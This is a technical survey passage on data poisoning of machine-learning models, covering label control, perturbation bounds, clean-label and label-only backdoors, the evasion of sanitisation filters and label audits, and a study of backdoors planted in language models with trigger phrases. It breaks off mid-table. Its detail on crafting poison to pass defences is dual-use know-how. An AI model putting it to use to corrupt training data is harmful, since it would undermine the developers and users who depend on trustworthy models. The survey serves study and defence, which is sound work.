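# Limits on data manipulation in poisoning attacks: label control, perturbation bounds and outlier filtering

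## What a poisoning attacker can change

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. A model such as a spam filter or an image classifier has numerical settings, called parameters, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model's outputs fit a large collection of examples. An attacker who can get altered examples into that collection can change the parameters, and therefore the model's later predictions, without modifying the finished model directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. NIST distinguishes poisoning from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and disguises an input at the moment of use.

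### From web page to model

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so everyone who trains on one downloads the pictures afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that when a website's domain name lapses, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture from the old address. They priced lapsed domains in ten datasets and found that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images, $60 would have bought 0.01%. Wikipedia can also be poisoned, because its official snapshots visit articles in a predictable order. An attacker can vandalise a page just before the snapshot reaches it, and the snapshot will keep the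 edit even if moderators revert it minutes later.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that an online movement now encourages people to attempt one, but adds that AI companies clean their data and that a commercial system is a hard target.

Next the photograph needs a label, the answer that the model should learn to give for it. The label may come from a paid annotator, the caption, the person who uploaded the picture or another program. In NIST's malware example, an attacker can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or some other external method determine its label. Similarly, the buyer of a lapsed domain can't change the caption, which is fixed in the index, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

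Before training, the developer may run data sanitisation, which removes suspicious points. Many sanitisation filters give each point an outlier score, which measures how unusual it is, and drop the points that score above a threshold. An attacker who cannot change the filter can still choose points designed to pass it.

The data that survives filtering goes to the training algorithm, which typically processes it in small batches. For each batch, the algorithm computes the loss, a number that measures the gap between the model's answers and the labels, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A poisoned photograph influences the model only through this calculation, when its batch is processed.

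*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes three training settings. A developer may train a model from random parameters, fine-tune a model that somebody else has trained, or outsource the training to another firm. A hostile firm can manipulate the data almost freely, because the customer never learns which data it used and can only check the accuracy of the returned model. Limits on data manipulation matter when the developer trains the model on data supplied by strangers.

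### What the attacker wants

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants the model to perform badly on inputs in general. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, added 3% poisoned data to the Enron email dataset and raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. NIST notes that developers can usually detect an indiscriminate attack from ordinary performance figures, but only after training the model.

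A targeted attacker wants the model to give wrong answers for one or a few chosen inputs, with no visible effect elsewhere. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a road-sign classifier that mistakes one particular stop sign for a speed limit sign but still classifies the great majority of signs correctly. Overall accuracy barely changes, so a routine accuracy check is unlikely to reveal the attack.

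In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that the model assigns a chosen label to inputs that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger. NIST credits the first such attack to BadNets (Gu et al., 2017), which added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. The attacker has to alter the training data and also get the trigger into the input when the model is used.

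### Labels, inputs or both

An attacker who controls only labels can mark an unaltered photograph of a stop sign as "speed limit". One who controls only inputs can alter the pixels but cannot choose the label. An attacker who controls both can create an example from scratch and give it any label. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) call these three cases label manipulation, feature manipulation and data manipulation in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned point carries the label that a careful human would give it.

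Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) express the same distinctions as three limits in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. The attacker may alter at most n examples, moving each input by at most a radius r (they write epsilon) and each label by at most ν. If r is zero, the attack is pure label flipping, and if ν is zero, the attacker can change only inputs. They also consider a less restricted attacker, who can replace up to n examples with arbitrary points, however far those are from the originals.

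An attacker's capabilities do not determine the attack's goal. *BadNets* needed control of labels and inputs to plant a backdoor. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) assumes an attacker who can change only labels, knows nothing about the victim's learning process and wants a single test point misclassified.

### How much data, and how much knowledge

The poisoning fraction is the share of the training data that the attacker has added or altered. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues calculate it by dividing the number of poisoned points by the total number of points, clean and poisoned. Some studies divide by the number of clean points alone, which makes little difference at low rates. For example, 30 poisoned points added to 1,000 clean ones give 2.9% by the first method and 3% by the second. Cinà and colleagues class a fraction of up to 10% as small and one of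 up to 30% as medium. They doubt that an attacker could often control much more, because the data in many applications come from many unrelated contributors.

For some attacks, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their fraction of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attacker could write each document freely, so the result provides little evidence about attackers who can only make small changes to existing examples.

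Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with full knowledge, also called perfect or white-box knowledge, has the training data, the model's design and the details of the training procedure. Few real attackers have all that, but researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case. An attacker with limited knowledge can gather similar data, train a surrogate model, optimise the poisoned points against it and rely on the effect carrying over to the real target. The line between full and limited knowledge is a matter of convention. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, for example, use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who has the data and the model but doesn't know the defence.

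### The two-level problem

Most optimised attacks are attempts to solve one mathematical problem, which has a second problem inside it:

*Choose P from F to make A(T, θ\*) as large as possible,*

*where θ\* is the value of θ that makes L(C ∪ P, θ) as small as possible.*

C is the clean training data and P is the set of poisoned points, so C ∪ P is the full training set. θ denotes the model's parameters, and L is the training loss, which measures the gap between the model's predictions and the labels. The second line describes ordinary training, which produces the parameters θ\*. T is the set of inputs on which the attacker wants an effect, and A is the attacker's score for the trained model on those inputs, such as its error. F is the feasible set, which contains all the points the attacker may use given the rules of the data, the labelling and any filter.

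A toy example shows how much F matters. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of its training values, which minimises the squared error. The clean values are 1, 2 and 3, so the model is 2. The attacker may add one value and wants the model to be as high as possible. If F allows anything from 0 to 10, the attacker adds 10 and the average rises to 4. If the added value must lie within 1 of the natural value 3, the best choice is 4 and the average rises only to 2.5. If a filter also removes everything above 3.5, the best choice is 3.5 and the average rises to 2.375.

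The score A depends on the attacker's goal. For indiscriminate damage, T is a sample of ordinary inputs and A is the model's error on them. For a targeted attack, Cinà and colleagues combine low error on ordinary inputs with the attacker's chosen answer on the targets. A backdoor attack uses the same combination, with the trigger added to the targets.

The problem is hard to solve because the attacker cannot score a candidate P without working out what training on it would produce. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) used an older, simpler kind of classifier, for which they could calculate how moving one training point changes the trained model. They moved the point step by step in whichever direction raised the error. A later survey, *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that a single point raised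 the error on images of handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%. The method finds good local solutions, but a better one may exist elsewhere. The computation required grows quickly for larger models, which is why heuristic shortcuts have become popular, as *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes.

Sosnin and colleagues found the true optimum by writing all of training as one optimisation problem, but only for small linear models, with the random starting point and data order fixed in advance. So for most models of practical size, a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack can fail just because the attacker searched poorly, even if there is a weakness.

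### Measuring a change

The perturbation is the difference between a poisoned input and the natural input from which the attacker made it. A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour, so the perturbation is also a list of numbers. For example, the perturbation to an image of only three numbers, each between 0 and 1, might be (0.03, −0.04, 0). A norm reduces this list to a single number that measures its size.

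- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, ignoring signs: 0.04.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
- The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed at all: 2. (Strictly it is a count and not a norm, but the name has stuck.)

A perturbation bound limits the size of an attacker's changes to the data. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), for example, scales all data to between 0 and 1 and caps the L-infinity norm of each change. Sosnin and colleagues use L-infinity for inputs and L0 for class labels. L0 suits labels because a label is either flipped or unchanged.

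Each norm permits a different sort of change. A white sticker on a stop sign alters a few pixel values by a lot, so its L0 norm is low and its L-infinity norm is high. A faint haze over the whole picture does the reverse. If every pixel value shifts by the same amount, the L2 norm grows with the size of the image while the L-infinity norm stays the same. For example, shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.04 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.04 but an L2 norm of about 15.5.

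### Three limits on a poisoned point

The attacker may have to leave each poisoned point correctly labelled, keep its perturbation within r, and get it past an outlier filter. Studies often impose two or all three of these constraints at once. The constraints are easy to confuse, but each can hold while the others fail. For example, a point that has been changed only slightly may still be mislabelled or caught by the filter.

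An unaltered image of a stop sign labeled "speed limit" has a perturbation of zero and a wrong label. NIST describes the opposite case, an early attack on spam filters in which Nelson and colleagues wrote spam emails containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the trained filter would start to block legitimate messages. These emails were correctly labeled "spam", and their text did not have to stay close to any existing email.

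An outlier filter compares each training point with the rest of the data, often in feature space, meaning the vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs. It cannot measure the perturbation, because it has no copy of the natural image that the attacker started from. Cinà and colleagues observe that in deep networks a small change to the pixels can produce a large change in those vectors. A correctly labelled stop sign with an invisible perturbation may therefore still be far from the other stop signs in feature space, and a filter could catch it.

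## Who chooses the labels, and what follows from it

An attacker has label control over a poisoned point if the attacker chooses the label that point has when training begins. The attacker in NIST's malware example has no label control, because antivirus software labels the file. In the two-level problem, label control means that the feasible set F contains every pair (x, y), where x is an input and y is a label. Without label control, the attacker picks only x and an outside labelling process g supplies the label, so F contains only the pairs (x, g(x)), and the attacker can change the label only by changing the input.

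### Why an attacker might use correct labels

Some attackers cannot choose the labels, because someone else assigns them after the attacker submits the data. Qiu (2022), in *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning*, gives the example of an attacker who uploads altered samples to public platforms, where the developers of large models may collect them. Other attackers could use any label but avoid wrong ones because someone might inspect the data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, assume an attacker who can inject any input-label pairs and keeps the labels correct only so that a person inspecting the data sees nothing odd. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, call correctly labelled poison "defensible", because the attacker can always claim that it came from the same source as the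 rest of the data.

An attacker without label control must get the labeller to assign the intended label to every point, whereas one who only fears inspection can mislabel points and risk being caught. If an inspector checks a random 1% of the data, ten mislabelled points have about a 90% chance of all escaping inspection. A developer who relabels all incoming data therefore takes label control away, while spot-checking the labels only makes it riskier to use.

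### From missing label control to limited changes

The usual argument that an attacker without label control must limit changes to the input goes like this:

1. Annotators label what they see.
2. A change that alters what they see either alters the label or exposes the point.
3. So the change must preserve the apparent class, meaning the class that a person would assign to the input.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to learn frog-like features under the label "bird", and gradually morphs a photograph of a bird into a frog. At some point the annotator will label the picture "frog", making it an ordinary frog example that doesn't help the attacker. Or the annotator will notice a strange blend of two animals and discard the picture.

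Real annotators make mistakes, which weakens the first premise, but random mistakes don't help the attacker much. Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of pictures and spread their errors evenly over nine wrong classes. If an attacker submits 1,000 pictures of frogs, hoping to get them labeled "bird", about 50 will be mislabeled, five or six of them as "bird". Annotators' mistakes are more useful to an attacker who works as an annotator. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, point out that crowd workers vary in quality and that their labels are noisy, so a colluding group can mislabel a dataset without standing out. Such a group controls the labels, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

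Automatic labellers are a more serious problem for the argument, because changes a person wouldn't notice can change a program's answer. Turner and colleagues note that small perturbations designed to fool one image classifier often fool others, even those with a different architecture. An attacker could therefore design a faint perturbation on a private model and hope that the developer's labelling program labels a dog as a cat. If this worked, the attacker would regain some control over labels, and the point would be mislabelled despite its tiny perturbation. Turner and colleagues used such perturbations for a different purpose, so this attack is an inference from their evidence.

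The attacker may also supply the model that produces the labels. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the predictions of an existing "teacher" model. Jha and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor in the teacher didn't transfer to the student, because the student trained on images without the trigger. The teacher assigned the attacker's label to images containing the trigger 99.8% of the time, while the student did so only 0.2% of the time. When the researchers optimised the teacher's labels to implant the backdoor, the student acquired it.

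Scraped captions may involve no annotator. Someone who publishes a captioned picture before the crawler arrives chooses both the picture and the caption, and only later filtering can keep them out of the dataset. The buyer of a lapsed domain controls only the picture, so a single web dataset can contain poison from attackers with and without label control.

The second premise is too strong. An annotator may notice a yellow sticker on a stop sign and still correctly write "stop sign" without suspecting anything. A visible change exposes the poisoned point only if the annotator thinks it strange, and it alters the label only if it alters the apparent class. So the argument supports a limit on *what* the attacker changes, but it supports a limit on *how much* only indirectly, because a small enough change is a safe way to preserve the apparent class. The next section covers how researchers choose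 the radius r.

### The label-consistent backdoor

Turner and colleagues tested how much harder poisoning becomes when the attacker must use correct labels. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images with 5,000 in each of ten classes. They started with the *BadNets* attack, applied to randomly chosen images with a 3-by-3 black-and-white corner pattern as the trigger. The attack worked with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

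Most of those images are plainly mislabelled, and Turner and colleagues showed that a crude filter could find some of them. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by loss. A frog labelled "bird" gets a high loss because the classifier assigns "bird" a low probability. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisoned ones, roughly 33 times the average of 0.6 in a random 300. Deleting those 20 would still leave about 80 in the data, slightly more than the attack needs. The filter is useful mainly as a warning, since an inspector who finds several mislabelled animals with the same corner pattern has good reason to distrust the whole dataset.

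Stamping the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class keeps every label correct, but the attack then usually fails. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned 25% of the target class (1,250 images) this way, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. The model can recognise a stamped bird from its beak and feathers, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern in the corner.

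Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify before adding the trigger, in two different ways. One uses a generative model G, a neural network that turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. They find latent vectors z₁ and z₂ that reproduce a target-class image and an image of some other class, then generate a mixture of the two:

*x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)*

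At τ = 0 the result is a reconstruction of the original image, and as τ grows it drifts towards the other class. (The formula printed in the paper swaps the two weights, but its pictures follow the convention used here.)

The other method is a bounded perturbation. Starting from a natural image x with its true label y, it looks for

*the x′ that makes L(x′, y, θ) as large as possible, with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.*

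L is the loss of a separate model with parameters θ, which the attacker has already trained, and ‖x′ − x‖ is the norm of the perturbation. The attacker keeps the true label and adds the trigger after the perturbation, so the bound limits the perturbation but not the trigger.

Larger changes made both attacks more successful but also made the labels less plausible. For the bounded attack, this held under both the L2 and L-infinity norms. Turner and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 and an L2 radius of 300 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and reported that every image they inspected at those settings still matched its label. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L2 perturbation of 300 spread evenly across them would change each by about 5.4.

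| Label rule | L2 radius r | Trigger in training | Poisoned images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any label | 0 | full strength | about 75 | very effective |
| Correct only | 0 | full strength | 1,250 | over 50% success for one class in ten |
| Correct only | 300 | full strength | 75 | over 50% success for half the classes |
| Correct only | 300 | faint (dog class) | 75 | ineffective |
| Correct only | 300 | faint (dog class) | 300 or more | effective |

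The faint trigger shifts the corner pixels by as little as 16 levels instead of turning them black or white. An attacker who expects someone to inspect the training data but not later inputs can put the faint trigger in the training data and use the full-strength one afterwards. Whenever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the full-strength version worked nearly 100% of the time. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, as developers often do, defeated the trigger in a single corner, but copying the pattern into all four corners more than made up for this. The model's accuracy on ordinary images didn't visibly change unless the attacker poisoned the entire target class.

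To check that the attack worked because the poisoned images were hard to learn from their natural features, Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on those images during training. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that on clean images and often lower. When they removed the trigger, the loss stayed high throughout, so the model was relying on the trigger and had not learned to recognise the animal. Adding a little random noise also strengthened the attack, but too much wiped out the natural features and weakened it.

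The attacker in the main experiments knows the model's architecture and has access to similar data. A weaker attacker, who designed the perturbations on a different architecture and dataset, did worse but still easily beat the version without perturbations. Because the perturbation is meant to raise a classifier's loss, the method does nothing to keep the poisoned images out of the inspector's top 300. The correct labels protect these images only when the inspector looks at them and sees, for example, a bird labelled "bird".

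### Correctly labelled points far from any natural input

Turner and colleagues kept their changes small because they started from natural images and wanted to preserve the class. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn from examples, also considers clean-label attacks with no perturbation bound. In *Robust learning under clean-label attack*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) let the attacker see the training set and one test point, then add any correctly labeled points. They measure the damage by the attackable rate, the probability that the attacker could get a random test point misclassified.

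In one of their examples, the inputs lie between 0 and 1, every true label is negative, and the learner marks as positive the longest interval that contains no negative example. With negative examples at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, that interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9. An attacker who wants the learner to get 0.3 wrong adds a negative example at 0.7. The longest interval now runs from 0.2 to 0.5, so the learner marks 0.3 as positive. The added point is correctly labelled, and it isn't a slightly altered copy of an existing example. If the learner instead marked as positive the shortest interval that contains all the positive examples, no correctly labelled point could cause this kind of error.

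Correct labels protect overall accuracy. Blum and colleagues assume that some classifier in the learner's family gets every label right. Under that assumption, any learner that fits all its training data keeps a low average error, however many correctly labeled points the attacker adds. The attacker can still cause errors on particular test points, and that risk depends on the learner and the structure of the problem.

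Linear classifiers separate two classes with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Their results on these classifiers depend on the margin γ, the width of the empty gap between the classes. With no margin and two or more dimensions, no learner can guarantee a low attackable rate, however much clean data it has. In the proof for three dimensions, all the training points are positive and lie on a circle on a sphere. The attacker draws a second circle that touches the first only at the test point, and places correctly labelled negative examples along it. The learner cannot tell which circle belongs to which class, so it misclassifies the test point half the time.

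With a positive margin γ, a learner can be robust by dividing the space into small balls and giving each ball the label of any training point inside it. This works because a ball narrower than the margin cannot contain both classes. But the number of balls and the amount of data needed grow exponentially with the number of dimensions n, and Blum and colleagues prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. In two dimensions, a different algorithm needs only about log(1/γ) · log log(1/γ) examples for a fixed error target.

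A single poisoned point can be enough to attack a support vector machine (SVM), which picks the linear boundary with the widest margin and is among the best learners when nobody interferes. Blum and colleagues construct a case with a margin of 1/8 in which adding one correctly labelled point keeps the SVM's attackable rate above ε unless the SVM trains on at least e^(n/128)/(768ε) examples. For n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and ε = 5%, this is roughly 690 million examples. The proof uses a worst-case distribution, so the figure doesn't predict how much data photographs would require. If the attacker can add at most t points, a learner that trains on separate blocks of data and takes a majority vote needs far less data, and the amount grows roughly in proportion to t.

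In an older line of theory, the attacker replaces training examples instead of adding new ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces this to Valiant's 1985 work on malicious noise, in which an adversary chooses each training example with probability p. The proofs that such noise defeats learning relied on wrong labels. In p-tampering, the adversary still controls each example with probability p but must label it correctly. A 2017 paper by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that this attacker can increase any learner's error on a chosen test point if the learner already gets that point wrong with non-negligible probability.

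Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody strengthened the result. If the learner gets the point wrong with probability μ on average over training sets, and ν is the variance of that error, the attacker can raise the error by nearly

*pν / (1 + pμ − p).*

For a deterministic classifier, ν = μ(1 − μ). If μ is 10%, tampering with a tenth of the data raises the error to about 11%, and tampering with half raises it to about 18%. If μ is zero, the formula gives no increase.

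They also worked out when learning survives indiscriminate attacks of this kind. When chance decides which examples the attacker may replace, learning remains possible for any constant p below 1, provided that it was possible without the attack and some classifier fits the data perfectly. An attacker who can write labels needs to change only about half of them to make a two-class dataset worthless. Even an attacker limited to correct labels can sometimes prevent learning by seeing each example before choosing which to replace, up to the same fraction.

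So correct labels don't force the attacker to make small changes. Small changes become necessary under a further constraint, such as a need to start from a particular image, or a person or program that rejects unfamiliar inputs.

### Attacks that change only labels

The opposite kind of attacker controls the labels but cannot change the inputs. Crowd annotation and distillation both create this situation, although Qiu calls it "a possibly overly strong threat model". The early attacks aimed to cause indiscriminate damage. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* describes one by Xiao and colleagues, who searched for the label flips that would harm an SVM most.

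Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, posed the same problem for linear classifiers with two classes. Finding the best set of flips would mean trying every subset of labels, so they flipped one label at a time, each time choosing the flip that most increased the loss on a separate sample. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8 on a breast-cancer dataset, by 4.5 on a spam dataset and by 6.0 on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. These figures describe a worst case on a small scale, because the attacker knew everything about the learner and each training set had only 100 points.

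A backdoor seems to require more than labels, since a model can hardly learn to respond to a trigger that it never sees in training. Jha and colleagues showed with an attack called FLIP that labels are enough. They train a model on conventionally poisoned data, with the trigger stamped on the images, and record how its parameters move. They then look for labels for the *clean* images that would move the parameters the same way. If θₖ is the recorded model at step k, θₖ₊₁ the model after a step on the conventionally poisoned data and φₖ₊₁ the model after a step on clean images with altered labels, they minimise

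*‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².*

The optimisation produces graded labels, such as "70% truck, 30% deer". The final attack flips only the labels for which the optimisation gives the most weight to a wrong class. Flipping 1,000 CIFAR-10 labels, or 2% of the total, made the backdoor work 99.4% of the time and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.8 percentage points.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attacker who looks for a trigger that already exists in the data, whereas FLIP's attacker has to work with a given one. A generative model searches for a natural feature, such as a certain background colour, that is easy to detect and unrelated to the class. The attacker gives the target label to the training images that show the feature most strongly. Later, the generative model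 adds the feature to any image the attacker wants misclassified. Averaged over six datasets, the attack succeeded 92.1% of the time with 0.5% of the labels changed and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

Jha and colleagues report that FLIP adapts well when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture. Xu and colleagues found it highly sensitive to an architecture mismatch and say that on average it needs an accuracy drop of more than 8 points to exceed 50% success. FLIP is a rival to their own method, and they tested it on more datasets than Jha and colleagues did. When they gave both attacks access to only a tenth of CIFAR-10, which is closer to what a single annotator might see, FLIP succeeded 20.4% of the time and their own attack 90.3%.

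### Repairing the labels

Label sanitisation tries to find and correct suspicious labels before training. The method of Paudice and colleagues compares each training point with its k nearest neighbours. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold η, the point takes that label. The method relies on the observation that the most damaging flipped points tend to lie deep inside the other class's region, where most of their neighbours have the other label. With 20% of the labels flipped, it brought the error back to roughly its level with clean labels on the cancer and spam data, and came close on the digits.

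Where the classes overlap, the neighbour rule also relabels genuine points, so it slightly raised the error when there was no attack. It needs a small trusted sample to choose k. Paudice and colleagues left for later work the case of an attacker who picks less damaging flips to escape detection. The rule itself could also be attacked, since *Geometric Algorithms for k-NN Poisoning* (2023) gives a label-flipping attack on nearest-neighbour classification with provable guarantees.

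Label flips that plant a backdoor are harder to find. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a tool that flags examples whose labels a model considers unlikely. Models have low confidence in random labelling errors, but the poisoned labels follow a pattern that the model learns easily, so it was at least as confident in them as in clean labels. Five training methods designed to tolerate noisy labels also failed to stop the attack, which still had a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10.

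Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, suspected that the problem comes from checking labels with a model that was trained on them. They changed 3% of CIFAR-10's labels with FLIP and applied the same neighbour test in different feature spaces. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the test rates a random poisoned point as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance. For a dog-to-cat attack, the test scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's features and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image network that was not trained on the dataset's labels.

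Their best audit on those features compares each image with the average of every class and deletes images that fit another class better. Against an attack that makes the model classify trucks as deer, it deleted 6% of the training images and cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, a published filter that uses the poisoned model's own features, deleted 20% and cut the success rate to about 1%. On dogs and cats, the audit deleted 5% and left the success rate at 24%. About 6 of those points are ordinary confusion that also occurs in a model trained on clean labels. Dey and Islam tested only FLIP. The attack of Xu and colleagues also puts wrong labels on recognisable images, so the same audit may detect some of them, but this is untested.

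An attacker who knows about the audit can choose flips that pass it. Against this attacker, the audit based on class averages found 1.4% of the flips on dogs and cats, while the simpler neighbour test, which had done worse before, found 58.5%. The neighbour test also left the attacker fewer flips to choose from, with only 5 available at the same level of stealth, compared with 579 for the class averages.

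This constrains an attacker with full label control in much the same way as an attacker with none, because a false label survives the audit only if the image already resembles the false class. Dey and Islam counted such images before running any attack, and found 265 dogs that could pass as cats by the neighbour test but no trucks that could pass as deer. When they restricted the attacker to flips that would pass, success on trucks and deer fell from 99.9% to 0.2%. On three pairs of classes with counts above zero, about a quarter of the attack survived the audit, regardless of the size of the count. Trucks and deer were the only zero-count pair they attacked.

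## How perturbation bounds are set and enforced

An attack may adjust a poisoned image hundreds of times, so asking an annotator after each adjustment whether it still looks like a bird is impractical. Researchers instead use a perturbation bound, which a computer can check, and they have defined it in several ways.

### Forms of bound

A perturbation bound is usually a hard limit on a norm, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, which is the form Turner and colleagues used. The points x′ that satisfy it make up a norm ball around the natural input x. This is an ordinary ball under the L2 norm but a cube under L-infinity, because L-infinity allows each value to change by up to r independently of the others.

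Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used a penalty on distance instead. They start from a natural "base" image b and look for the image x that minimises

*‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,*

where f gives an image's position in feature space and t is the image that the attacker wants misclassified. The first term pulls x towards t in feature space, and the second makes any departure from b costly. A penalty sets no maximum, so x can end up far from b if that brings it much closer to t. Shafahi and colleagues tuned β until the poisoned images looked realistic.

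In their harder experiments they also blended a faint copy of t into the base image before optimising, replacing b with

*γt + (1 − γ)b.*

Here the limit is on γ, the opacity. They used 20% and 30%, and judged that 30% was often hard to recognise in small CIFAR-10 images while 50% was noticeable. Qiu observes that human experts detect the blend more easily as the opacity rises. An opacity limit allows much larger changes than the usual norm bounds. If a value is 0.2 in the base image and 0.9 in the target, a 30% blend moves it by 0.21, or about 54 of the 255 brightness levels. The distance penalty doesn't count this change, because it is measured from the blended image. Turner and colleagues also limit the strength of the change, by using a faint corner trigger.

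In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) combined two limits. Their attack first recolours the image, changing each colour by at most 0.04 in any coordinate of a colour space that separates lightness from hue. It then adds a perturbation of at most 8 levels to each value. They took the recolouring method from an evasion study, which used a looser limit of 0.06. Since the two changes can add up, the finished image may differ from the original by more than 8 levels.

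A perceptual distance drops the comparison of pixels altogether. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used one called LPIPS to limit evasion attacks. They run both images through an image-recognition network, rescale the numbers that each layer produces and join them into one long vector φ(x) for each image. The distance between the images is then

*d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,*

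with the L2 norm, and the attacker must keep it below a threshold. Nothing in the definition depends on whether the attacker alters training data or later inputs.

### Projection

Optimised attacks improve an image in small steps. If a step takes the image outside the bound, projection brings it back. For an L-infinity bound, projection clips each value to within r of the original, then to the valid range from 0 to 1.

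With r = 8/255, or about 0.031, the ball around a pixel value of 0.98 runs from about 0.949 to 1.011. Pixel values cannot exceed 1, so the final value must lie between about 0.949 and 1. If a step raises the value to 1.03, the first clip returns it to 1.011 and the second to 1. If a step lowers it to 0.90, the first clip returns it to 0.949 and the second changes nothing. This pixel can therefore darken by 8 levels but brighten by only 5.

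To enforce an L2 bound, the attacker shrinks every component of the perturbation by the same factor. With a bound of r = 0.025, the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0), whose L2 norm is 0.05, becomes (0.015, −0.02, 0). An L-infinity bound of the same size would give (0.025, −0.025, 0), which keeps more of the change but alters the ratio between the components.

A penalty works more gently. After each step, Shafahi and colleagues replace the current image x̂ with

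*(x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ),*

where λ is the step size. If λβ were 0.25, this would move every value a fifth of the way back to the base image. A value that had gone from 0.50 to 0.60 would return to 0.58, whereas clipping at 8/255 would return it to 0.53. In an additional experiment, they swapped the penalty for a hard limit of 2 levels, clipped after every step, and the attack still succeeded every time. That was an easy setting for the attacker, because the victim retrained only the last layer of the network.

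LPIPS has no such formula. One method from Laidlaw and colleagues searches the straight line between the original and altered images, halving the interval ten times to find a point where the distance meets the bound. That point satisfies the bound, but a better allowed image may lie off the line.

In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) observed that hard projection often pushes values to the edge of the ball, adds noise to parts of the image that don't need it and produces visible fine-grained artefacts. They replaced the hard limit with two penalties, one tied to a limit for each pixel value and one on differences between neighbouring pixels. In one comparison at 8/255, this raised the attack's success rate from 51.9% to 97.8%.

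The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image quality that rises as the average squared change falls, went from 29.8 decibels with the hard limit to 36.9 with the penalty, so the average squared change fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. An image in which every value moves by the full 8 levels scores about 30.1, so the hard-limited images had used nearly all of their allowance. But a penalty doesn't guarantee that every pixel stays within 8 levels, so the two versions didn't have quite the same bound.

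### The same radius on different images

The same L-infinity radius lets an attacker make a larger change, measured by L2 norm, to a large image than to a small one. Moving all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74. Moving all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by the same amount gives about 12.2.

| Change | L-infinity | L2, 32 by 32 image | L2, 224 by 224 image |
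|---|---|---|---|
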